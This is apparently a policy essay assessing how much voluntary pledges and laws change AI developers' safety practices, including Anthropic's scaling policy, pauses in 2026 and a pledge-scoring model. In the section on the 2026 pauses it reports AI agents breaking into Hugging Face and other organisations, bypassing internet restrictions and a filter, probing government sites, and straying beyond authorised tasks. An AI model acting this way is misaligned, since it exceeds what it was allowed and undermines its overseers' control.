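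The voluntary policy is also partly subject to law. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If Anthropic claimed in a Risk Report to have a safeguard that it knew it didn't have, California could probably fine it, even though no law required the claim. A voluntary promise to build the safeguard next year would be much harder to enforce.

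### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to adopt and publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. For companies that had already published one, such as Anthropic, this part of the commitment had no depth. The others had to write one, and probably needed new staff and tests if they took the commitment seriously.

Only four companies had published frameworks when Alaga and colleagues proposed their grading rubric later that year. METR counted twelve by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories still had none. The pledge may have prompted many of the new frameworks, though companies could also see that regulation was coming. Some signatories without a framework may feel the commitment no longer applies to them because they don't build frontier models.

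The Seoul commitments left the contents of a framework largely to each company. Four of the twelve companies in METR's comparison, for instance, set no conditions for halting development. *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank, says the commitments also lack the whistleblower protections common in similar texts. The pledge was therefore deepest for the companies that were already doing the least, and even they could satisfy it with a fairly undemanding framework.

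The Seoul commitments also complicate the baseline for SB 53. A comparison with practice in September 2025 treats the frameworks companies wrote because of Seoul as things they would have done anyway. This is the right comparison for measuring what California added, but the law would have looked much deeper compared with practice in early 2024. A pledge with no legal force may have produced many of the changes that the law then made compulsory, as the North Sea declarations did before the European directives.

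### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting these requirements. A company that follows the code gets a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, while one that refuses must show compliance with the act by other means.

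CSET judged in July 2025 that the code's safety chapter went "far beyond current industry practices". The chapter requires signatories to assess four kinds of risk, set measurable risk tiers in advance, and release a model only when every systemic risk is at an acceptable level. Recent reviews had found that almost no company had defined how much risk it would accept, so the code has considerable depth compared with existing practice.

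But the code lets each company decide what level of risk is acceptable. A developer that sets its limit high enough can complete every step and release the model it would have released anyway. The code therefore requires a deep change in how companies make and document release decisions, without necessarily requiring them to decide differently.

Measured against existing law, signing the code adds detail to duties a company already has, because the AI Act already requires evaluation and risk reduction. Comparing the act and the code, taken together, with earlier practice can show how much Europe changed developers' conduct, but isolating the effect of signing requires comparing signatories with a company that chose another route.

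*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI as a signatory to the safety chapter only. Meta is not on the list, so its later conduct could be compared with theirs. But Meta probably refused to sign because of what the code would have required of it, so its conduct would be a poor guide to what the signatories would have done without signing.

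Anthropic's compliance framework is weak evidence of the code's influence. The company's first summary of the framework didn't mention harmful manipulation, but the Transparency Hub's July 2026 description does. Manipulation is one of the four risks that the code requires every signatory to assess, and California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include it. If Anthropic added it because of the code, then the code changed the document and perhaps the testing too.

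### Audits in Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois enacted a frontier AI law, Senate Bill 315, in July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, it is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers' safety practices. California's governor had vetoed an earlier bill that included audits, and its successor, SB 53, dropped them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

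For a company that already complies with California's SB 53, much of the Illinois law repeats existing duties. Both laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and both require a framework and a report with each new model. The Illinois law does shorten the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. If *l* is what California requires, only the differences between the two laws can add depth.

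The audits are the main difference. Auditors will check whether a developer follows its framework, and the full report will go to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General, with a redacted summary for the public. This is a smaller change for Anthropic, which has already promised an outside review about once a year, than for a company that has never let anyone check. Even a strict audit doesn't make the framework more demanding, because if a developer promised 10 hours of biological testing, the auditor would only confirm that it did 10 hours.

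The audit duty, like most of the law, takes effect only on 1 January 2028. By then, large developers may have begun regular audits for other reasons, and the duty would add less to existing practice than it seemed to when the governor signed the law. If they begin because the duty is coming, the audits should still count as an effect of the law.

In September 2026, the Associated Press and NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a voluntary White House accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI's framework had already scored well for board oversight, so a committee probably changes little at OpenAI.

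Appointing an external auditor is a larger step for most signatories. If they do so promptly, the accord could bring audits more than a year before Illinois requires them. From 2028, the promise would add little for companies that the Illinois law covers, unless the accord's audits are broader. Until someone settles what powers the auditor has and what questions it will examine, the signatories will have a lot of influence over how deep the promise is.

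### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders generally can't see how long a developer tested a model, which safeguards it had already planned, whether a test delayed a release, or what executives would have decided without a written rule. A detailed framework might describe what a developer has done for years, or it might have been drafted in a few weeks.

SB 53 will give the state some of this information without making it public. Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report on incidents, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers won't be able to compare one developer's conduct before and after a commitment. Developers can also redact trade secrets and security details from their published documents, though they have to keep the unredacted information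 for five years. Investigators could therefore reconstruct some of a company's past practice.

In endorsing SB 53, Anthropic argued that the law should require more detail about tests and safeguards. That detail would provide a baseline only if it covered the period before a commitment as well as after it. A developer publishing a new framework could state, for each important safeguard, what it had done over the previous year, what it had already planned to do, and what the framework would change.

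The entry for the promise of 200 hours might read, "150 hours per model last year; 200 hours already in next year's budget before drafting began." Past practice alone would suggest a depth of 50 hours, but because the 200 hours were already budgeted, the promise probably added nothing, at least for the first year. An auditor could check the budget without publishing it, and a developer that lied about it might face a fine under SB 53.

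Anthropic says it will keep old Roadmaps online and report where it missed its goals, and its Risk Reports must describe noteworthy changes in safeguards. The reports that large developers publish in California during 2026 and 2027 will also show how much they used outside evaluators before the Illinois audits begin. Researchers could use these records to compare each company with its own earlier practice. They have less evidence of this kind for SB 53.

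The pollution studies compared treaty members with non-members. Researchers will find it harder to compare AI companies that a law covers with those it doesn't. There are perhaps eight large developers, so a change of leadership at one could look like the effect of a law. Smaller developers outside the law also publish less, so researchers know least about the companies they would need as a control group.

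## What AI developers did when their commitments became costly

Outsiders rarely know what a developer would have done without a promise, but they can see what it does when keeping the promise becomes expensive. A promise has changed a company's conduct if the company holds back a lucrative model because it promised to finish certain safeguards first, but not if it complies by publishing a test report it would have published anyway.

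Suppose keeping a promise costs a developer *c*, in lost sales or a lost lead over its rivals. The developer also has its own reasons to act as promised, such as fear of lawsuits or of hurting people, and would accept a cost of up to *w* for those reasons alone. Breaking the promise would cost it a further *k* in trust, staff or fines. It keeps the promise if *c* ≤ *w* + *k*, but the promise makes the difference only if

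*w* < *c* ≤ *w* + *k*.

Let *w* be $30 million and *k* be $40 million. If a delay costs $20 million, the company would delay even without a promise. If it costs $50 million, the company delays because of the promise. If it costs $80 million, the company breaks the promise or, if it wrote the promise itself, rewrites it.

A costly delay is therefore better evidence than a cheap one that the company's framework made a difference, but only if *w*, the most its executives would give up for a delay without a promise, is low. If an accident frightens them and raises *w* to $60 million, they would accept the $50 million delay without a promise. A pause that follows an accident is therefore much harder to credit to the framework.

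### Scores for the White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, which included testing models before release, protecting model weights and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined over the following year. In an early study of the companies' conduct, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed rubric for the commitments and scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their conduct. The study did not measure what companies gave up to keep their promises, or compare their conduct with a baseline.

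The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven scored zero. A company could score zero because its security was poor or because it had published nothing about it.

The scores measure publicly visible compliance. OpenAI had hired outside experts to test GPT-4 before the White House asked for a commitment, so it would probably have earned some of its 83 percent without making one.

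### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more dangerous models. The company promised to pause if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time, which could have become very expensive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

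The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, explain that the 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version broadened this to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But the exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was binding.

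The policy faced a small test in February 2025, when Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then nearly ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, rivals were rushing out their own models and Anthropic was closing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, ordered more tests and later called the decision painful. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. This is weak evidence that the policy had any effect, because many companies would delay a product for a week after such a warning from their own staff.

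The safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025 are better evidence. It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, which meant stronger security, better defences against jailbreaks and extra systems to detect and refuse dangerous requests. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME (*New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*) that the company wasn't certain the model needed these safeguards but couldn't rule it out. Anthropic had described them long before it had a model that might need them. It put considerable effort into building them and used them when it could have argued that the model fell just short of the threshold.

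It is harder to say how much of this the promise caused. TIME pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic could penalise it for breaking the policy, except by thinking less of it. If *k* was small, the promise could have changed Anthropic's decision only within a narrow range of costs. Anthropic's leaders also plainly worried about biological weapons, so *w* may have been high. The promise most plausibly affected timing, since a written threshold gave the company a reason to have the safeguards ready by the time the model was.

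Anthropic had also made some of its promises easier to keep shortly before they applied. Eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, leaving out sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that people were more likely to misuse one through jailbreaks.

In 2023 Anthropic had also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including the tests that would warn of the higher level. It dropped the promise about tests in March 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had set only high-level thresholds for ASL-4 when it released Claude Opus 4. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated". Both changes may have been sensible, but because of them the launch complied better with the policy then in force than with the original.

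### What version 3.0 removed and kept

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the general promise to pause.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing when safeguards are inadequate | Implied promise, with an exception for careless rivals | Delays promised only in certain competitive situations |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | In place | Anthropic will keep them whatever its rivals do |
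| Security against state-backed thieves | Required at a later level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Models that automate AI research | A case that risks are acceptable, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, with a "strong argument" recommended for the whole industry |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

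Anthropic's main reason for giving up its promise to pause was that the danger depends on what every developer does. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company argues that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up the promise before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind, and nobody can observe what it would have chosen.

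Its other reason was about honesty. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic into very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave it a reason not to make the declaration. A company facing a cost above *w* + *k* can therefore break its promise, rewrite it, or decide that the condition for keeping it hasn't been met. If the company itself judges whether the condition has been met, the depth of the promise can distort that judgement.

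Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards. It did weaken its commitment to build stronger ones later, as one would expect if depth is what makes a promise hard to keep. The promise to maintain ASL-3 could still become deeper if competition intensified.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic for announcing the policy change before breaking the old promise in practice. But he argues that people had relied on that promise, and that abandoning it makes future agreements harder, both among AI companies and between them and governments. In a second post, he calls the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can rewrite it whenever it likes.

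Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive, because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause. If they were right, the old promise was deep as written but would have had little effect when it mattered most. Still, they think the promise had benefits that are now lost. While it stood, deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn more public scrutiny, and an actual pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Reporting that the risk is too high while carrying on anyway won't be as convincing.

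They also suggest promises that Anthropic could have made on its own without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. The company's argument about competition doesn't explain why it left these out.

### Clauses tied to competitors

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve what it calls a highly capable model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

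A third clause covers individual safeguards. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic's promise to delay while ahead lasts only as long as its lead. Suppose it needs nine months to make its safeguards strong enough and has a four-month lead. It must wait until it no longer believes the lead is significant, which will take at most about four months, and can then proceed even if the safeguards are unfinished. The longest delay the clause can require is roughly the time the safeguards need or the length of the lead, whichever is shorter.

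If two rivals are a month behind and one of them has weak safeguards, neither clause requires Anthropic to delay, because it is no longer clearly alone in front and its competitors can't all make a strong argument for safety. A close race against a careless rival is also when Anthropic would lose most by delaying, so the clauses require restraint mainly when it would lose little. Anthropic could reply that restraint would also do the least good in a close race, because the careless rival would carry on regardless. That is a reasonable defence of the clauses, but it doesn't make them deeper commitments.

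Since April 2026 the policy has also said that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but this wording guarantees no depth.

### xAI's missed deadline and late model card

xAI failed to keep some promises that were much less expensive than a pause. When it published a draft framework in February 2025, it said it would release a revised version within three months. TechCrunch's *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (2025) reported that the deadline passed without one, and the new version came out in August.

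In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's tests and risks. The card is dated 20 August, six weeks later. Companies that release models weekly or monthly may feel they can't wait for a report, though halting development would demand far more of them than writing one. If xAI wouldn't delay a release for a document, its promise that it "may" shut down a dangerous system deserves little weight.

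Even so, if xAI had never written a framework, it might have published nothing about Grok 4, and critics would have had fewer grounds to fault the company.

### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back work that they could have continued.

| When | What the company did | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused work on its unreleased model Astra that did not meet stricter controls | It could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for cyberattacks |
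| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models |
| August | Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests |
| September | OpenAI paused most training and tool use for its most capable models | Agents had got around internet restrictions and probed government sites |
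| September | OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks |
| November | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | No particular incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI's framework best explains the first of these. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at critical capability levels, and Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) tied the restrictions to a possible Critical rating. But OpenAI had learned about the Hugging Face break-in less than three weeks earlier, so its executives had good reason to be careful even without a framework. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating, and two days later it began giving selected customers a version of Astra that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. The framework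 may have changed how OpenAI released the model, but it didn't delay the release for long.

The two-week training pause looks more like a response to the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the pause along with OpenAI's plan to revise its rules, which suggests the company didn't think the existing ones were good enough.

News agencies disagree about what led to the September pause. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that an agent had bypassed a filter and consulted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press pointed to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. In both accounts, an incident led to the pause rather than a threshold in the framework. Axios had also reported a Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in earlier that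 month, so OpenAI had legal and political reasons to stop as well.

The shelved release is harder to classify. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. A model that goes beyond its instructions is dangerous, but also a bad product that could expose its maker to lawsuits, so *w* was probably high. A headline on Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) dates the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November. The delay to OpenAI's next model may therefore have lasted only weeks, which could still be expensive in such a competitive market.

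An announcement can also suggest a bigger sacrifice than the company is making. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because safety concerns made it a bad time. But Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* notes that OpenAI had already indicated it was unlikely to be ready before 2027. OpenAI therefore gave up very little by ruling out 2026.

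Anthropic described its August pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after disclosing the three break-ins. Its voluntary policy didn't require the pause. As Williams and Freund noted, version 3.0 of the policy had removed its references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal category. Anthropic's separate compliance framework does cover cyberattacks, so the law may have had some influence, but the incidents are enough to explain the pause.

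### A threshold crossed just before the share sale

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold for automated research. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which cites Gizmodo, Anthropic warned in a filing with the American securities regulator on 2 November that it might be nearing the threshold. By 10 November it treated the threshold as met in the filing. Its shares began trading nine days later.

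Under version 3.4, Anthropic must carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment systematically and find jailbreaks better than outside bounty hunters do. It had already done at least part of this work. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that, by Anthropic's own assessment, it reached its jailbreak goal for chemical and biological weapons on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was non-binding, and Anthropic had said it was only moderately confident of meeting it. The obligation to reach that standard had little depth compared with Anthropic's practice in October, though it may have had a good deal compared with its practice in February, when it set the goal.

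Anthropic's readiness to declare the threshold met fits its argument about honesty, since the declaration no longer carried a general promise to pause. Securities law is another possible explanation. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, told Hindustan Times that proper disclosure limits a company's liability for fraud if a disaster follows. The declaration also may not have been costly. Techkoll reports that Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, claims Anthropic tells potential investors that its competitive advantage is AI that can improve itself. If so, some of them would have welcomed the news.

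An earlier promise probably played a part too. In September, Amodei had pledged to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Six METR researchers have had that access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic activated its new measures immediately after METR's report, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic impulsa IA autoevolutiva ante alertas de riesgos catastróficos*. Neither its framework nor any law required Anthropic to let outsiders examine its internal data and interview its staff, and it did so just before the largest share sale on record, which is one of the better signs of depth in a voluntary AI pledge.

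### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The company would use the time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports.

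Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models. Other reports mention only the training delay and some limits on how the company uses new models, so the delay is safer to rely on.

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks could lose it much of its lead over rivals. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay would use up half of that lead. But smaller-scale work continues and will recover part of the lost time, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement.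 The delay evidently didn't frighten investors, but the rise doesn't prove that they liked it, since the essay announcing the delay also described how Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software.

The competitor clauses probably didn't require the six-week delay. Anthropic now said that it had crossed the relevant threshold, but if American companies are only months apart, it can hardly have had clear evidence that nobody else would cross it soon. There was also no strong evidence that all its competitors had adequate safeguards. The policy did require some of the security and alignment work that Anthropic planned to do in those six weeks, so it may be a better explanation for the work than for the delay.

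Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, though it came after months of incidents across the industry. He also had a political reason to delay. In the same essay, he called for laws that would let authorities block the training of unsafe models, and he is more persuasive if his own company has slowed down.

Anthropic will also test a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next generation, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The measures changed what Anthropic did, at some sacrifice, but they don't commit it to do the same next time.

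### Judging the cases without a comparison group

Anthropic removed its general promise to pause in February 2026, then held back training twice before the end of the year. This doesn't rule out that the promise had been the main source of restraint, because other things changed too. The models became more capable in 2026, and several broke into other organisations' systems, so *w* probably rose by more than enough to make up for the lost promise. Anthropic might have paused sooner, or for longer, if it had kept the promise.

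OpenAI is a poor comparison for Anthropic. It paused in the same months under a different framework, which points to a shared cause such as the break-ins, but it was also dealing with a larger incident of its own, and each company was watching the other. xAI can't serve as a comparison either. AI companies choose their own promises, just as governments choose which treaties to join, and a company that neglects its framework probably differs from Anthropic in many other ways.

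Failures are easier to interpret. When a company removes a promise because keeping it might be too burdensome, nobody needs a comparison group to see that the promise didn't hold. The promise may still have had an effect before then. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before a pause was necessary, but the promise may well be the reason the ASL-3 safeguards were ready in May 2025.

For the promises that companies kept, the best available evidence of deep commitment is how they made the decision. METR's researchers at Anthropic might be able to find out who proposed the November delay, whether anyone cited the policy, and what the company would otherwise have done with the six weeks. Anthropic's next decision will also be evidence, because Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if its safeguards aren't good enough by January. An extension without a new incident would be stronger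 evidence of a deep commitment than the first six weeks were, because each extra week would hurt Anthropic more if rivals kept training.

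## How to score a precise, firm pledge to weak safeguards

Someone who scores a pledge on the day a company publishes it can't yet know what the company will do when keeping it becomes expensive. The scorer has the text, some evidence of current practice and perhaps an expert's view of how much protection would be enough. A pledge that is exact and enforceable but requires only weak safeguards is awkward to score, because the result depends heavily on how the scorer combines this information. This is easiest to see with invented numbers.

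Experts rate how well a developer protects its model weights on a scale from 0, where any employee could copy them, to 100, where even a foreign intelligence service would fail. The developer is at 50 today and could make one of four pledges:

- A: it will keep protection at 50 or above, with yearly outside tests and a fine for each lapse.
- B: it intends to move towards 80.
- C: it will raise protection to 80, with the same tests and fines as in A.
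- D: it intends to stay at around 50.

The scorer gives firm pledges 0.9 for form and vague ones 0.3. The form score covers how exact the wording is, as well as legal force and monitoring. Many scorecards do the same, although Raustiala would count wording as substance.

Higher numbers are now better, so depth is the required level *r* minus the baseline *b*, or zero if *b* is higher. Dividing by the points still available gives a score between 0 and 1:

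depth score = max(0, *r* − *b*) / (100 − *b*).

If the baseline is today's 50, pledge C scores 30/50, or 0.6. Pledge B gets the same score if the scorer takes its aim at face value.

| Pledge | Form | Depth | Average of the two | Form × depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: firm, requires 50 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| B: vague, aims at 80 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| C: firm, requires 80 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
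| D: vague, aims at 50 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

### What averaging and multiplying hide

Averaging ties A with B because it lets good form make up for missing depth. Yet A requires no change, while B's target would close more than half the distance to perfect protection. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building a single score from several measures, points out that weights in an average set the rate at which one quality can be traded for another, whatever the scorer meant them to express. In this example, a tenth of a point of form is worth 5 points of protection. A developer that starts with D can gain 0.3 either by rewriting it as A, which takes a lawyer an afternoon, or by raising D's target to 80.

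Equal weights are also a choice. B scores higher than A if depth counts for slightly more than half, and A scores higher if it counts for slightly less. The number of criteria can change the weights without anyone deciding to change them. For example, a scorecard with three equally weighted criteria for form and one for depth would give A 0.68 and B 0.38. Some of the form criteria would probably overlap, since a fine is hard to impose without exact wording, so the average would count much the same quality twice. A scorecard with no criterion for depth, such as the one by Stelling and colleagues, in effect gives depth a weight of zero.

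Multiplying the form and depth scores avoids the tie between A and B but creates one between A and D, so the outside tests and fines add nothing to the score. It also gives B the same 0.18 as a firm pledge to reach 60 (0.9 for form and 0.2 for depth), even though that pledge would probably bring a small improvement and B offers a large one that may not happen.

This second tie would make sense if the form score were the probability that the company delivers, because both pledges would then yield 9 points on average. But nobody has shown that firm wording triples the chance of delivery, and the North Sea ministers achieved a good deal with declarations that had no legal force. Multiplying can also penalize vagueness twice. A strict scorer might decide that "towards 80" requires only 55, which cuts B's depth score to 0.1, and then multiply by 0.3 for the same loose wording, leaving 0.03.

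Multiplying does give developers better incentives, because a developer that is weak on one measure has more reason to improve it. The company behind A gains nothing from better wording, but 5 more points of protection would raise its score from 0 to 0.09. For B, which is weaker on form, raising form by 0.1 adds 0.06 to the score, while raising depth by 0.1 adds 0.03. The OECD makes a similar case for geometric averages, which take a root of the product and therefore rank these four pledges in the same order.

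The OECD advises against both kinds of average when no amount of one quality should make up for a lack of another. It suggests methods that use only the order of the scores on each measure. By order alone, C is at least as good as every other pledge on both form and depth, and D is no better than any of them on either. Ranking A against B requires deciding how much form is worth compared with depth.

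### Reporting form, depth and adequacy side by side

A scorer could avoid that decision by publishing the measures separately and letting readers pick the one they need. The scorer should also include adequacy, because neither form nor depth shows whether the safeguards would be good enough. If experts agree that protection below 70 leaves an unacceptable risk of theft, the four pledges rank differently depending on which measure the reader uses.

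| What the reader wants to know | Order of the pledges |
|---|---|
| Which could an outsider most easily enforce? | A and C, then B and D |
| Which asks for the most change from today? | B and C, then A and D |
| Which would be enough if the company met it in full? | B and C are 10 points above the line, A and D 20 points below |
| Which is most likely to stop protection from falling below 50? | Probably A, then C, then B and D |

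The last row is a judgement rather than a calculation. C requires more than A, so a company in financial trouble has more reason to abandon C, and protection could then fall below even 50. A state insurance regulator worried about cutbacks could therefore reasonably prefer A to C, but someone who thinks 50 is already dangerous should not.

Ranking companies on each measure would embarrass them as much as a combined ranking, and a company that comes last may improve as a result. Separate rankings would also prevent the company that made pledge A from using its high mark for form to suggest that its models were well protected. A single number is more likely to be read, and few journalists will print three columns. The OECD treats combined scores as a starting point and recommends taking them apart to show which components produce a result. Publishing a combined score is a sensible compromise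 as long as its components and weights appear next to it.

### What a promise not to get worse is worth

A scores zero for depth because the calculation assumes that protection would otherwise stay at 50. Competition might instead lead the company to cut its security budget. If protection would fall to 30 with probability 0.3 and stay at 50 otherwise, A has an expected depth of

0.3 × (50 − 30) + 0.7 × 0 = 6 points.

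This is much less than C's 36 points on the same assumptions, but it is above zero. A scorer has to work out the depth for each possible future and then average, because averaging the baselines first can hide the risk. Suppose protection has a 30 percent chance of falling to 30 and an equal chance of rising to 70. The average baseline is then 50 and A appears to add nothing, but it still prevents the same fall in the same 30 percent of cases.

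D also has an expected depth of 6 points on paper, but a company under pressure can drop a vague intention more easily than a duty with tests and fines. If A would hold in nine such cases out of ten and D in three, A would prevent an average loss of 5.4 points and D 1.8. Multiplying form by today's depth gave both pledges zero, so that score left out the cases in which A's firm form is most useful.

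Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic defended the law on similar grounds. It wrote that, by making existing practices mandatory, the law ensured that they "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improved or competition grew. The word "quietly" matters because the law still lets a developer weaken its framework openly. If the probability of a fall dropped from 0.3 to 0.2 because of publicity, for example, the law would save 2 points on average, not 6.

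The probability of 0.3 is invented, but companies have weakened their written commitments. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released a month before the final version, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and began to allow the argument that a model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. An early version of OpenAI's framework set up a team to look for new categories of risk, but the later version omits this commitment. These changes don't show that the companies cut their actual safeguards, so they support a probability above zero but not a specific figure.

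Trade policy offers better evidence that a promise to change nothing can have a large effect. In the 1990s, China's exporters paid low American tariffs under a status that Congress voted every year on whether to revoke. The House of Representatives passed a bill to revoke it three times. In 2000 the average tariff was 4 percent, and without the status it would have been 31 percent. When China joined the WTO in 2001, the United States made the low tariffs permanent but left the rates largely unchanged, so the commitment had almost no depth when measured against current practice.

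Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, estimated that removing the threat of higher tariffs accounted for about a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005. Firms that want to export often have to spend money they can't recover, on new machinery or on finding buyers, so many wait if a tariff might soon wipe out their profits. Exports grew fastest in industries that had faced the largest potential tariff increases, and the effect appeared only where starting to export required such spending. The effect remained after accounting for changes in what Americans were buying from other countries and in what China was selling elsewhere. However, the estimate of a third comes from a model, and many other things changed in China during those years.

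The threat didn't have to be very likely. In *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty*, Khan and Khederlarian (2019) used monthly trade data to infer that firms saw about a 3.2 percent chance each year that China would lose its status. Losing it would have raised tariffs by 27 percentage points, so the expected increase was less than one point a year. Over a decade, though, a steady annual risk of 3.2 percent gives a 28 percent chance of at least one revocation, close to the 0.3 in the example of pledge A.

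The studies differ on why the threat mattered. Khan and Khederlarian found that firms responded mainly to the tariff they expected, while Handley and Limão attribute a large part of the effect to uncertainty itself. If Khan and Khederlarian are right, a scorer who reports expected depth captures most of the value of a promise like A. If uncertainty also matters a lot, expected depth understates that value, because other people change their plans once they can rely on the promise. For instance, a rival AI company might spend more on its own security if it knew the first company couldn't undercut it by spending less. This is only a guess about AI, whereas customs data recorded how exporters behaved.

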